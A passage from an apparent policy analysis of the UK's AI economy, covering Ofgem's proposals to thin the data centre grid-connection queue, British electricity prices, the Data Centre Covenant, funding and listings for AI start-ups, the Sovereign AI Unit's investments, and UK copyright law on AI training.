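3. The network companies work out what cables, substations and upgrades the project needs. If a local connection would affect the transmission network, NESO assesses it too.
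4. A project that is ready enough gets an offer with a connection date and a place in the queue.
5. The developer accepts and puts up security for the cost of the work. The network companies then build the connection and switch it on.

Local network companies have a legal duty to connect premises on request, with some exceptions, as Bird & Bird's *Reflections on the U.K. government’s pledge to turbocharge the data centre industry* explains. But the duty does not create spare capacity, and a data centre that needs a new high-voltage line has to wait until it is built.

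The system is weakest at the fourth step. Under the wider reform of grid connections, a new power station has to be both ready and needed, and the rules cap how much of each type a region can connect. According to CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), a project that uses electricity only has to be ready, which it can show through land rights or planning status, so no rule limits connection offers to the number of data centres the country could use. The trade association techUK put the resulting wait at up to eight years in *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*.

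### Why the queue reached 125 GW

Ofgem's *Curate*, a consultation published on 29 July 2026, gives the best account of the problem. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the queue of projects waiting to draw power from the grid grew from 41 GW to 125 GW. About 315 data centre projects account for some 73 GW of this. By comparison, Great Britain's peak demand in 2025-26 was 45 GW.

Most of these data centres will never be built. Ofgem estimates that building all of them would cost £693bn, or about 23% of the UK's GDP. It compares this with a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend around $650bn on AI infrastructure worldwide. According to Bambridge (2026), in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*, Ofgem's public statement put the data centre share of the queue higher, at 80 GW or more. On either estimate, the queue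 is many times the roughly 4 GW the UK would have to add to reach 6 GW by 2030.

*Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the wider reform cut Britain's connection queue from over 700 GW to 283 GW. That figure mainly covers projects that would supply or store electricity, so the cut does not mean that data centres have moved up their own queue. The reform also shows that a place in the queue is not secure, since 210 of the 340 advanced projects with protected connection dates will have their date or connection point changed.

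The data centre queue grew quickly because joining it can be profitable even for someone who never builds anything. Land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, and a place in the queue lets its holder build but doesn't require them to. Suppose a property company holds places for five 100 MW sites. It may need to sell only one to make a profit, but the network companies still have to plan for 500 MW.

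Serious developers add to the queue too. A company that wants one data centre may apply at several sites, because any of them could fail to get planning permission. That is sensible for each company, but it makes grid capacity scarcer and gives everyone more reason to apply early. Developers also changed at least 9 GW of transmission applications from batteries to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025.

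Engineers spend time on studies for sites that will stay empty, and a data centre with land, money and a customer may wait behind one that has none of them. The queue is also a poor guide to where network companies should build, so consumers may pay for upgrades in the wrong places.

### The fee and milestones Ofgem proposed

Ofgem wants developers planning data centres of 40 MW or more to put up between £237,500 and £712,500 for each megawatt they request. This is 2.5% to 7.5% of the average cost of building a data centre, which Ofgem puts at £9.5m per megawatt. A 100 MW project would have to put up between £23.8m and £71.3m when it accepts a connection offer. The developer would get the money back when the site switches on. If the project drops out, the developer would lose the money and consumers would benefit through lower network charges.

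With this fee, the company with five sites would have to secure between £119m and £356m, and selling one site while abandoning the other four would cost it between £95m and £285m. Projects already in the queue would also face the fee, but they could leave without paying before it took effect. If the threat of the fee works, much of the queue may disappear before Ofgem collects anything.

The fee is high by foreign standards. Ofgem cites charges per megawatt of €40,000 in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and apparently $70,000 in Georgia, though it considers all three imperfect comparisons. It understands that the Spanish charge has had little effect on the queue, which supports charging more.

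To check that the fee would not deter viable projects, Ofgem modelled the annual return on a hypothetical 100 MW data centre:

| Year of connection | Return with no fee | With a 2.5% fee | With a 7.5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 14.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| 2032 | 14.7% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 2035 | 14.7% | 14.0% | 13.0% |

The model assumes that the developer deposits cash, which is the most expensive way to provide the security. Even so, most of these losses look bearable. But if the slow network delayed a viable project's connection from 2029 to 2035, the fee would reduce its return by more than three times as much, because the money would be tied up for longer.

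The fee may also be a smaller change than it looks. Ofgem examined 19 data centre projects and found that under the current rules the median project must provide security worth 7.9% of its construction cost. A separate reform, which Ofgem was still considering in July, would cut the initial security to an average of about 0.2%. If both changes went ahead, a typical project in the sample would have to provide about 2.7% with the lowest fee and 7.7% with the highest, which is still slightly less than now.

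That seems to conflict with Ofgem's argument that holding a place in the queue costs little, though the 19 projects may not be typical of the speculative ones. The new fee could still be the stronger deterrent, because a developer that quit would lose all of it, even if the network companies had spent little on the connection.

Developers broadly accept the idea of a fee. Of 120 responses to an earlier call for evidence, 76 supported some kind of fee, but only 18 supported the version Ofgem then chose. More favoured versions in which the security changes as a project advances. Ofgem preferred a single payment because it is simple and discourages weak applications at the start, but it accepts that a developer that has already paid has less reason to reconsider a failing project.

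Ofgem's other proposal would set milestones that developers must meet or risk losing their place in the queue. They would have to show that they have a credible customer, have ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and have the money and technical ability to finish. This tests more directly whether a project is real, but good projects could also fail the customer requirement, since a developer with a distant connection date may struggle to find one.

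These changes should make the queue reflect real demand more accurately, but they cannot supply much power by themselves. Even if nine tenths of the data centre capacity in the queue dropped out, over 7 GW would remain, which is more than the UK needs to add by 2030. Where the local network is full, the remaining projects would have to wait for new equipment or accept a more limited connection. Hogan Lovells describes some options Ofgem is exploring, such as supply that the network can interrupt and supply that increases in stages. Staged supply suits a data centre that opens one hall at a time.

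The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem said it would take decisions later in 2026. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, expected the first phase to be in place before the next round of connection applications. Whiter writes in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* that central government will choose the "strategic" projects that get priority. That could help a hospital's computing supplier get connected before a property company, but it also gives developers a reason to lobby ministers.

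### Nscale's delay in Essex

Nscale, a British company that provides AI computing, planned to open a £2bn data centre in Loughton, Essex, in 2027, with Microsoft as the main tenant. Cawley (2026) reported on 3 October, in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, that Nscale had learned the site could not get enough power from the grid until the 2030s.

Microsoft's withdrawal became public about two weeks later. Microsoft had been the site's only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that Nscale said it remained committed to the site.

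The delay probably caused the withdrawal, but EconoTimes noted that Reuters gave no reason and that Microsoft declined to comment. A company that needs computing in 2027 has little use for a building that gets its power several years later, and a discount on the rent is unlikely to change that.

Nscale's trouble also shows a risk in Ofgem's milestones. The company lost a credible customer after a grid delay and might now struggle to show that it has one. Unless the final rules allow for delays that the network causes, a project like this could lose its place in the connection queue.

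### Why British electricity is expensive

In Britain's wholesale market, the most expensive power station needed at a given time generally sets the price, and it often burns gas. Electricity prices therefore tend to follow gas prices, even when wind farms supply much of the power. Bills also cover the cost of networks and government policies, such as support for renewable energy. The United States produces a lot of cheap gas, so fuel for its power stations costs much less.

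This year's war in the Middle East pushed up gas prices again. In June, techUK and twelve other organisations asked ministers to publish the framework, announced in the 2025 Budget, for controlling levies on energy bills. Burnham's government has since cut VAT on household electricity to zero, as LSE's *Britain’s VAT cut and the hidden cost of the data centre boom* describes, but this does not reduce companies' bills.

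The Social Market Foundation (2025), a think tank, found that UK electricity prices were four times those in the United States and 46% above the median of 31 International Energy Agency countries. It added that European competitors could supply greener electricity at substantially lower prices, which matters to data centre operators with climate targets. Amazon and OpenAI, which would both gain from cheaper power, commissioned the study, according to Greenberg's *Big Tech Urges UK Energy Reform for AI Data Centres*.

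Other evidence supports the finding, though. In *High UK Electricity Prices Continue into 2025*, the blogger Turver pointed to government data showing that the UK had the highest industrial electricity prices in Europe in the first half of 2025. TechRadar has since reported research putting UK prices at 4.4 times those in the United States.

A 100 MW data centre that runs at full power all year uses 876,000 MWh of electricity (100 MW × 8,760 hours). Suppose it pays £240 per MWh in the UK. That price is only an illustration, but the other two in the table follow from it and the Social Market Foundation's ratios:

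| Where the data centre buys power | Price per MWh | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £240 | £210m |
| Median country | £164 | £144m |
| United States | £60 | £53m |

The British site would pay about £158m a year more than the American one. A very large customer may negotiate a lower price, but if the UK price were £160 and the ratio of UK to US prices stayed the same, the gap would still be £105m a year.

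The data centre in Ofgem's model earns about £150m a year in rent. At £240 per MWh, electricity alone would cost a British tenant slightly more than electricity and rent together would cost in the United States, assuming the same rent there.

This comparison leaves out the chips, which can cost considerably more than the building and cost about the same in either country. Including them makes the difference in electricity costs a smaller share of the total cost. Chips also lose value quickly, so a company that already owns them may pay a high price for power now rather than leave them idle.

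### Cheaper power in AI Growth Zones

Data centres have had little help with their electricity bills so far. In its response to the 2025 industrial strategy, techUK complained that the criteria for energy relief did not mention data centres. The main exception will be a discount for those in AI Growth Zones. According to Mondaq, it should start in April 2027 if the legislation is ready in time and will be worth up to £24 per MWh, depending on location.

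The discount would save the 100 MW data centre at most £21m a year. This would reduce the illustrative British bill by only a tenth and close 13% of the gap with the United States. A saving of that size might well sway a company choosing between Scotland and northern England, but the difference between Scotland and Texas is much larger.

The discount has a sound economic basis. When Scottish wind farms produce more electricity than the network can carry south, the system operator pays some of them to stop and pays power stations elsewhere to replace the lost output. A data centre on the Scottish side of the bottleneck can use some of the power that would otherwise be wasted. The government would share the saving by exempting these data centres from part of the wider system costs. Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027* reports the government's stated intention that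 other customers should not pay more as a result.

That promise may be difficult to keep. A data centre runs all day and all year, so it adds to demand even on still winter evenings, when Scotland has no surplus wind and power is scarce and expensive. The promise is more credible if the discount depends on using less power at such times, which some AI work allows. A company can pause training a model for a few hours more easily than it can switch off a chatbot.

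Even a well-designed discount would reach only the companies that run data centres in the zones. Nearly half the firms outside the technology industry in techUK's March poll wanted lower energy costs, but the discount would not help most of them.

### What the Data Centre Covenant offers

The Data Centre Covenant, which the government published with the October Budget, deals mainly with the wait for a grid connection. HM Treasury encourages all data centres to meet the Covenant's five tests, but requires this only of "strategic" ones that want extra help. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) summarises the tests and the help on offer.

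| Test | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Cover the energy costs they create; make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request |
| Local communities | Agree a plan for local investment, linked to the size of the development |
| Environment | Use energy and water efficiently; reuse waste heat where there is a local customer; publish annual figures |
| Jobs and suppliers | Fund apprenticeships; favour UK suppliers; support British AI hardware |
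| Security | Provide reliable compute for the NHS and other public services; share relevant information with government |

The environmental test is the only one with a firm number. New sites should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means using no more than 0.3 units of electricity on cooling and other equipment for every unit that reaches the computers. Most of the other tests use words such as "substantial" and "meaningful", so their effect will depend on how strictly ministers interpret them.

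Projects of sufficient strategic value can get four kinds of help:

- Ministers can reserve grid connections for them, or give them capacity that other projects have released.
- NESO and the network companies will look for places where capacity may be available before 2030.
- The government will help transfer connection contracts dated before 2030 from other data centres.
- In exceptional cases, a site may generate its own power temporarily while it waits for the grid.

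Transferring contracts may be the quickest way to help a company like Nscale, because the capacity already has a connection date. But it could undermine Ofgem's work by giving speculators another buyer, if holders can sell their contracts to favoured projects at a high price. The commitment fee would reduce this risk, since a holder facing a loss of tens of millions of pounds has less power to hold out for more.

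On-site generation could get a data centre running years earlier, but the government intends to allow it only for "exceptionally strategic projects", when the other three measures could not secure capacity in time, and under conditions on matters such as energy security. The limits make sense because on-site generators often burn gas, and a "temporary" plant that runs until the 2030s would produce years of emissions. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander that the Covenant as a whole would "throw our climate commitments under the bus".

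Developers still cannot tell whether they qualify, because HM Treasury published the Covenant without defining a strategic data centre and promised further details later. Bot Mutiny also found no stated penalty for failing a test, so a data centre that needs no help can ignore all five tests. That would matter less if the help proved valuable, since the developers with the largest projects usually need power most.

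The first test is also hard to reconcile with the Growth Zone discount. HM Treasury wants data centres to pay their fair share of energy costs, but the discount exempts some of them from part of those costs. Ministers can defend both only if the sites that get the discount save the electricity system at least as much as the discount is worth.

### Whether price or capacity is the bigger obstacle

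Industry responded to the Covenant with cautious approval. Peter Griffiths of Argyll Data Development told Koopman that the government had "finally recognised" that its AI ambitions depend on electricity as much as investment, but said the test was how quickly it could turn proposals into working infrastructure. Langford (2026) argued in *The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* that the Covenant would deliver value only if energy suppliers, developers and operators planned together. Langford works for SmartestEnergy, an energy supplier that would presumably like to take part in that planning.

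Neither comment addresses the argument that Britain's real problem is the price of electricity. A member of a UK Parliament committee said that OpenAI had recently shelved Stargate UK, a planned AI infrastructure project, citing energy costs and AI regulation. That decision is the strongest evidence for the argument, and is more persuasive than a survey answer. However, OpenAI had also helped pay for a study calling for cheaper power, and companies do not always give every reason for a decision.

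TechRadar's survey is weaker evidence. In it, 32% of "AI-first" businesses said they would consider moving computing work overseas because of power costs, compared with 18% of traditional firms. Firms that would consider moving this work may never do so, and those that do would still be using AI.

High electricity prices and limited grid capacity seem to stop different projects. Nscale chose Britain despite its prices but could not get the power, while OpenAI blamed the price. If ministers cut prices without expanding the network, more developers would join the queue for a connection. Expanding the network without cutting prices might connect buildings that struggle to find tenants. In February, techUK's *UK cannot delay action on power and infrastructure to sustain digital leadership* (2026) reasonably named both electricity costs and connection delays as threats to investment.

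For data centres due to open by 2030, grid capacity is probably a more urgent problem than price, because they cannot buy power at any price if the network cannot deliver it. Price is the more urgent problem for the much larger number of businesses that only want to use AI, because they already have a grid connection but still pay British electricity prices. Lower business electricity bills would help both groups, but would cost the Treasury or other customers far more than speeding up the queue for grid connections, which may explain why the government started with the queue.

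## Money for growing AI companies and the choice to list abroad

Growing British AI companies can raise hundreds of millions of pounds, but very little of it seems to come from British investors. This supports much of what Barney Hussey-Yeo of Cleo told City AM in March, when he said that early-stage money was plentiful but founders list abroad because the London Stock Exchange "isn't fit for purpose". His complaint is reasonable, but it is much more about who profits from AI than about how many British firms use it.

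### How companies raise money as they grow

| Stage | What the money is for | Usual investors |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Building a first product | Wealthy individuals, small venture funds |
| Series A and B | Finding customers and hiring staff | Venture capital funds |
| Series C and later | Expanding quickly, often abroad | Large venture funds, pension funds, big technology companies |
| Stock market listing | Raising money from the public; letting early investors sell | Fund managers, individual savers |

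Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, most of which fail, and rely on a few big successes. Later funding rounds need much bigger funds. A fund that wants no more than 5% of its money in one company can invest £10m if it has £200m, but it needs £2bn to invest £100m. A country with many small funds can therefore have plenty of money for start-ups but hardly any investors able to lead a £100m round.

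The stages also affect each other. Venture funds usually have to repay their own investors after about ten years, so they must eventually sell their shares in the companies they back. An early investor who expects to find no buyer in Britain will steer the company towards American money from the start.

Hussey-Yeo thinks the shortage is in the last two stages. He said the United States had more capital available and stronger incentives for fast-growing companies, and that without changes Britain would "continue to export the value it creates".

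### Who paid for the 2026 funding boom

UK companies raised more money in the first half of 2026. Young (2026), in *Start-ups raise record $17bn but British money misses the party*, reported that UK start-ups raised a record $17bn (about £12.6bn). Barclays data covered by Ingham (2026), in *Digital and tech firms take £11.6bn of £14.4bn UK equity haul*, showed that equity investment in UK companies rose 26%, with four fifths of it going to digital and technology firms.

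But only 16% of the large start-up rounds involved a British investor, so foreign investors must have led at least 84% of them. This is a rough guide to later-stage funding, because a large round is not always a late one, but it fits Hussey-Yeo's account well.

Research by Barclays and the data company Beauhurst suggests the same. Overseas investors put nearly £10bn into high-growth UK companies over the same six months, and 44% of the deals they backed were in AI companies, according to Business Quarter's *Foreign investors put nearly £10bn into UK growth companies* (2026). The overseas investment would be about two thirds of the £14.4bn, although the two figures may not cover the same companies.

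Companies in Britain can raise plenty of late-stage money, but very little of it comes from British investors. A founder who needs £100m can often get it, though probably from an investor in California, who may want the company to hire, sell and eventually list in the United States.

The figures give less support to Hussey-Yeo's confidence about early funding. *UK tech funding nearly doubles to $15.3bn* (Young, 2026), which used a separate count, reported that fewer companies were sharing the money. Most funding rounds are small and early, so this fall probably affects start-ups first. A founder who wants £500,000 and does not work on AI can struggle to raise it even in a year when total funding reaches a record.

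Like Hussey-Yeo, more than 260 founders and technology leaders want more investment. Prolific North's *Andy Burnham urged to 'back British tech'* (2026) reported that in July they urged Burnham, then about to become Prime Minister, to unlock it. From the left, Common Wealth's *We Aren't the Champions* argues that building up British start-ups will be a "Sisyphean task" while the UK venture market remains subordinate to the American one. If so, extra public money for start-ups may mainly give American investors a better choice of companies to buy into.

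### How much a foreign listing matters

Some of Britain's best-known technology companies have chosen to list in New York. The chip designer Arm listed there in 2023, and in July 2025 shareholders in the payments company Wise voted to move its main listing to the United States. Founders often expect a higher share price there, because more investors and analysts specialise in technology.

Listing abroad is probably the least damaging part of the problem. Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge, and British savers can buy its shares. London loses fees, some tax on share trading and a little of the expertise that would attract the next company.

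A takeover matters more because the buyer gains control. If founders and their investors find a London listing unattractive, selling to a large American company is often the easiest alternative. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, long before it was big enough to list.

### Changes to listing rules and pensions

The government has tried to make London more attractive. In July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority relaxed its listing rules, so that companies no longer need a shareholder vote for most large deals and founders can more easily keep extra voting rights. In her 2025 Budget, Reeves gave shares in newly listed companies a three-year exemption from the 0.5% tax on share purchases. She also let larger companies offer staff tax-favoured shares, which helps them compete with American firms for employees.

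These changes remove some minor obstacles, but they cannot create investors willing to pay New York prices. Wise's shareholders voted to leave London a year after the new listing rules took effect. Easier rules were not enough to keep Wise, though one company is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

Pension funds could be some of the missing British buyers. In 2023 the government said that workplace pensions whose payouts depend on investment returns had under 1% of their savings in unlisted companies. In May 2025, 17 pension providers agreed to aim to invest at least 10% of their main default funds in private markets by 2030, with half of that in the UK. The government expected this to put about £25bn into the British economy.

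Private markets also include infrastructure, property and loans, so growing technology companies will get only part of the £25bn. If they got a tenth, that would be £2.5bn over about five years, or £500m a year. British companies raised nearly 30 times that annual amount in six months of 2026. Pension money could still help if it let a few British funds grow large enough to lead late funding rounds. But pension managers have a duty to savers and should not buy a poor investment just because it is British.

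The government also plans to put £5bn into growing companies through the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank. In June, Reeves said the bank had made its largest ever direct investment, in the quantum computing company Oxford Quantum Circuits. She also announced £150m for a fund that backs AI hardware companies. The bank is making a cornerstone investment, an early commitment big enough to persuade other investors to join. This is a sensible way to use limited public money, as long as the private investors would not have invested without it.

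### What the Sovereign AI Unit has done

The Sovereign AI Unit opened on 16 April 2026 with £500m. By June it had made three equity investments and given computing time to six other companies. Computer Weekly named the six as Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. The unit has since bought more shares:

| Company | What it works on | Investment public by |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that lets different models and chips work together | April |
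| Ineffable Intelligence | Algorithms that learn from experience | May |
| Isomorphic Labs | Designing medicines | May |
| Olix | AI chips | August |
| Cusp AI | Designing new materials | August |
| Fractile | AI chips | November |
| Agon | Training and testing autonomous defence systems | November |

Details of the May investments come from Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026), and details of the August ones from Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*. Seven equity investments in about seven months is quick for a new public body, but it is much too early to know whether any will succeed.

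The UK Sovereign AI Fund normally invests £1m to £10m and offers each start-up as much as a million hours on an AI chip, according to *Backing British AI Startups*. That is enough to run 114 chips continuously for a year. At an illustrative £2 an hour, the full allocation would be worth £2m, which is useful for a young research team but far less than leading developers use to train their models.

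Five of the six companies gave the fund the first option to invest in their future rounds in return for computing time, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups*. This is a good deal for taxpayers if the fund can afford to use those options, though £10m buys a smaller share of a successful company as it grows.

Fractile shows how quickly that happens. In November it raised more than £500m in a single round, about as much as the unit's original budget, at a valuation of over £5bn. The unit and the British Business Bank invested alongside private investors including CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A £10m investment would have provided at most 2% of the round and bought about 0.2% of the company.

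The unit may have invested much more than that. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* cited a report in The Telegraph that the unit was investing hundreds of millions of pounds. Even £200m would be 20 times its stated maximum and two fifths of its original budget, so the reported figure may be the size of the whole funding round rather than the state's share. If the report was correct, the unit is committing a large share of its original budget to one chip company.

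A normal investment covers much more of a smaller round. Agon raised $70m, or about £52m, so £10m would have been nearly a fifth of the total. The unit's money therefore best suits fairly young companies, but Hussey-Yeo thought Britain already had enough money for companies at that stage.

The October Budget made little difference to this. HM Treasury put the extra money for the fund at £60m, while the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) put it at £140m. The larger figure probably also includes £60m for the unit's procurement scheme and £18m for a chip design academy, which would bring the total to £138m.

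Despite what the unit's name suggests, more than a third of its companies were American-owned, as Darling (2026) showed in *Who owns the future?* using freedom of information disclosures. That would be at least four companies if he counted the nine backed by June. One is Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Alphabet, a company with little need for £10m from the British state. Public money may still persuade such companies to do more of their work in Britain, but it does little to reduce dependence on American owners.

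### The government as a customer

Public bodies can also help a young company by buying from it. If a start-up worth £50m raises £10m by selling new shares, the new investors own a sixth of it. If it wins a £10m public contract instead, it has to do the work, but the founders give up no shares and other customers get some evidence that the product is worth buying.

Small companies often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash or track record that buyers require. The unit's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* is meant to remove those barriers. Companies can get some payments upfront and keep the intellectual property they create. The first four competitions cover NHS productivity, more efficient computing, defence systems and the security of AI agents.

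The scheme's main risk comes after the trial. A start-up may build a good system for managing hospital appointments and then have to sell it to one NHS trust after another, each with its own budget and software. Unless some trusts become regular customers, the scheme will have paid for research without creating much of a market.

The government has set up a £400m chip fund to equip the next national AI supercomputer, and says it will act as a first customer for British companies. The fund is four times the size of the whole competition scheme. Hardware companies need large orders because they spend heavily on designing a chip before they can sell any.

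Under the quantum pledge, worth up to £1bn, the government will buy quantum machines only once British companies can build them at commercial scale. Unless the contracts include payments before then, most of the money will go unspent for years, and the government formed after the next general election, due by 2029, will have to honour the promise.

This protects taxpayers, but a company cannot use an order it may win in 2032 to pay its engineers in 2027. Suppose an investor requires a 20% annual return and sees an even chance that a company will win a £100m order, payable in six years. The investor would value that order at about £17m today (£100m × 0.5 ÷ 1.2⁶). The promise should therefore help companies raise private money, but much less than its face value.

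A British quantum company may run short of money or accept a foreign takeover offer. In 2025 the American company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, one of Britain's leading makers of quantum computers, for about $1.1bn. The British Business Bank's investment in Oxford Quantum Circuits helps with this problem because the company gets the money before it has a finished product to sell, but investing that early also puts more public money at risk.

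### The letter asking for £20bn

In September 2026, executives from companies including BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria signed a letter asking Burnham and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for at least £20bn over five years. The British AI company Cosine coordinated the letter. Koopman reported that the signatories also wanted a plan within 90 days, by 27 December, and a ten-year strategy with support from all the main parties.

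Most of the money would go to computing, power, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries, according to *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026). The signatories also asked for funding for British models and a faster way for the state to buy AI in urgent cases.

This would average £4bn a year, 32 times the yearly average for the Sovereign AI Unit's original £500m. The comparison overstates the cost to taxpayers, because the £20bn includes private co-investment and state purchase guarantees. But the request is still far larger than anything the government has offered.

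Many of the signatories' companies could earn money from such a programme. Cosine is building a British AI model, Lumen Sovereign, with partners including BT, HSBC and BAE, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). It plans to train the model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer and already receives computing time from the Sovereign AI Unit. BT sells networks, HPE built Isambard-AI, and Kainos and Sopra Steria sell technology services to government.

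The signatories also define sovereignty fairly loosely. Telefónica Tech belongs to a Spanish group, Leonardo is Italian, HPE is American and Sopra Steria is French. Their involvement suggests that much of a £20bn programme could go to foreign-owned suppliers. That does not make the security argument wrong, and a foreign company can run a data centre reliably under a British contract.

The letter also does little to address Hussey-Yeo's complaint. Public-sector orders would help some British companies grow, but more data centres would not give Cleo a reason to list in London.

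### Whether the owner's nationality affects adoption

The nationality of an AI company hardly matters to most firms that use its products. If a Leeds accountancy practice pays £300 a year for each employee's AI subscription and saves time worth £2,000, it gains £1,700 per employee whether the supplier is in London or San Francisco. Ownership affects who receives the profit from the £300. If that profit is £100, UK corporation tax at 25% would bring the Treasury £25.

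These numbers are invented, but the user's gain should usually exceed the supplier's profit, or firms would have little reason to adopt the tool. So a pound spent helping a manufacturer find a use for AI may do more for Reeves's pledge than a pound spent on chip company shares.

The strongest economic reply is that a dominant supplier could later charge £1,500 for the same subscription. Darling warns that AI could become another essential service whose owners extract money from their customers. But a British company with no competitors could raise its prices too. Firms are better protected if they can switch easily between several suppliers, including foreign ones.

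Successful companies also train people who go on to start others, which is a good reason to want them in Britain. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, has continued to do this under American ownership. Isomorphic Labs grew out of it, and the founder of Ineffable Intelligence used to work there. Those two companies are among the Sovereign AI Unit's first three equity investments.

As with data centres, national security is a better argument for British ownership, but only in fields such as defence and health. When the state buys from British start-ups, such as when a hospital uses their software, it can both adopt AI and help the companies grow.

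## Unsettled rules for developing and using AI

The regulatory complaint that City AM printed in March is really about UK copyright law, which is strict on AI training rather than unclear. A company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model usually needs permission. Most firms never train a model, and their problem is working out how existing laws on negligence, privacy and professional conduct apply to AI tools. The government promised new powers to relax some rules for trials, but the legislation, due this autumn, seems to be late.

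### What copyright law allows

In their City AM article, Vinous Ali of Startup Coalition and Antony Walker of techUK compared British copyright law with the rules in the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU. Both had testified on the subject three months earlier at the House of Lords hearing transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025).

Copyright matters here because of how developers train models. A large model learns from billions of pieces of text, images or other data, and the developer has to copy them first. Lawyers call this kind of automated analysis text and data mining. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how some other countries treat it:

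| Where the copying happens | Can a developer train a commercial model on protected works without permission? |
|---|---|
| UK | Usually not |
| EU | Yes, unless the owner opts out |
| Japan | Yes, under certain conditions |
| United States | Developers say the "fair use" doctrine allows it; courts are still deciding |

Ali and Walker were right that these rivals are more permissive, though not in every respect, since the EU makes developers disclose information about their training data. City AM's suggestion that the United States is clearer is harder to defend, because Ali and Walker acknowledged that its framework was "contested in the courts".

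UK copyright law has an exception for non-commercial research, but commercial training in the UK still requires a licence, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explained in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). A company can still train a model in California and sell it to British customers. The photo agency Getty Images tested this by suing Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. The High Court then ruled in 2025 that the model did not infringe copyright because it did not store Getty's pictures.

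Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty could expose some developers to claims over models they trained abroad. That might affect British AI users more than anything the government has done on copyright.

### How the government dropped its own proposal

In December 2024 the UK government asked for views on four options. It published its impact assessment of them, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the day after the Mais lecture.

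| Option | Likely effect on AI | Likely effect on creative industries |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Little competitive training of general-purpose models in the UK | Licensing market keeps growing |
| Require licences in all cases, including for imported models | Some foreign developers may delay products or leave the UK | More licensing income, but possibly worse AI tools |
| Let developers copy works freely | Most helpful to AI companies | Less reason to invest in new work |
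| Let developers copy works unless the owner opts out | Some help to AI companies | Uncertain; depends on whether opting out works |

Ministers originally preferred the opt-out. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected it, many of them from creators who thought it would be impractical and would let AI compete with them using their own work. The count is a poor measure of public opinion because many people sent template letters. But some AI companies and researchers also disliked the compromise, which they considered more restrictive than the rules abroad.

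On 18 March, Kendall told MPs that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). She promised work on four narrower subjects: digital copies of people's voices and faces, labels for AI-generated content, creators' control over their work, and help for independent artists.

The technology industry was disappointed. The trade association techUK said in *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026) that the government had "effectively parked" the main question, and that this would hold back the development and adoption of AI. Publishers were happier to wait, and their association ALPSP fully supported taking time over reform in *In response to the UK Government DSIT DCMS IPO report* (2026).

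Creative groups want more than the current law. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Written evidence (AIC0001)* asks ministers to state that any company offering a model in the UK must follow UK copyright law when training it, even if it does so abroad. The Lords committee's proposals were less drastic. According to LexBlog, it recommended ruling out the opt-out and making developers disclose more about their training data.

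The narrower work has been slow. In August, officials replying to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, were still promising to look at best practice on disclosure. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to ask the government when it would launch the consultation on digital copies, which had been due that summer, and which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after Burnham reorganised departments (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). In early December, the law on AI training was the same as in March.

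Rules are also still changing in other countries. Australia was considering a copyright opt-out much like the one Britain had dropped, according to a leaked plan covered in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

### Whether copyright law costs Britain investment

Copyright law probably keeps some AI training out of Britain. The government knows of no company that trains frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, in UK data centres, and developers cite copyright as one reason. But the United States also has much cheaper electricity and far more computing power, so changing copyright law alone might bring very little training to Britain.

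Nobody has a good estimate of the economic effects of the UK government's four copyright options. The government put no money value on any of them and admitted in its report that the evidence was limited and uncertain. Technology companies have published economic modelling, but a review summarised in the Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) faults it for treating copyright as the main constraint on AI growth, ahead of skills, computing power and energy. The Copyright Agency collects money for rights holders, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the criticism fits the evidence from data centre projects, which have struggled to secure power and tenants.

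A figure in Ali and Walker's own article also counts against a large effect. They wrote that AI start-ups raised roughly a third of all venture capital for UK technology companies in 2025. The start-ups raised this money under the copyright law that Ali and Walker were criticising, though they might have raised more under a looser one.

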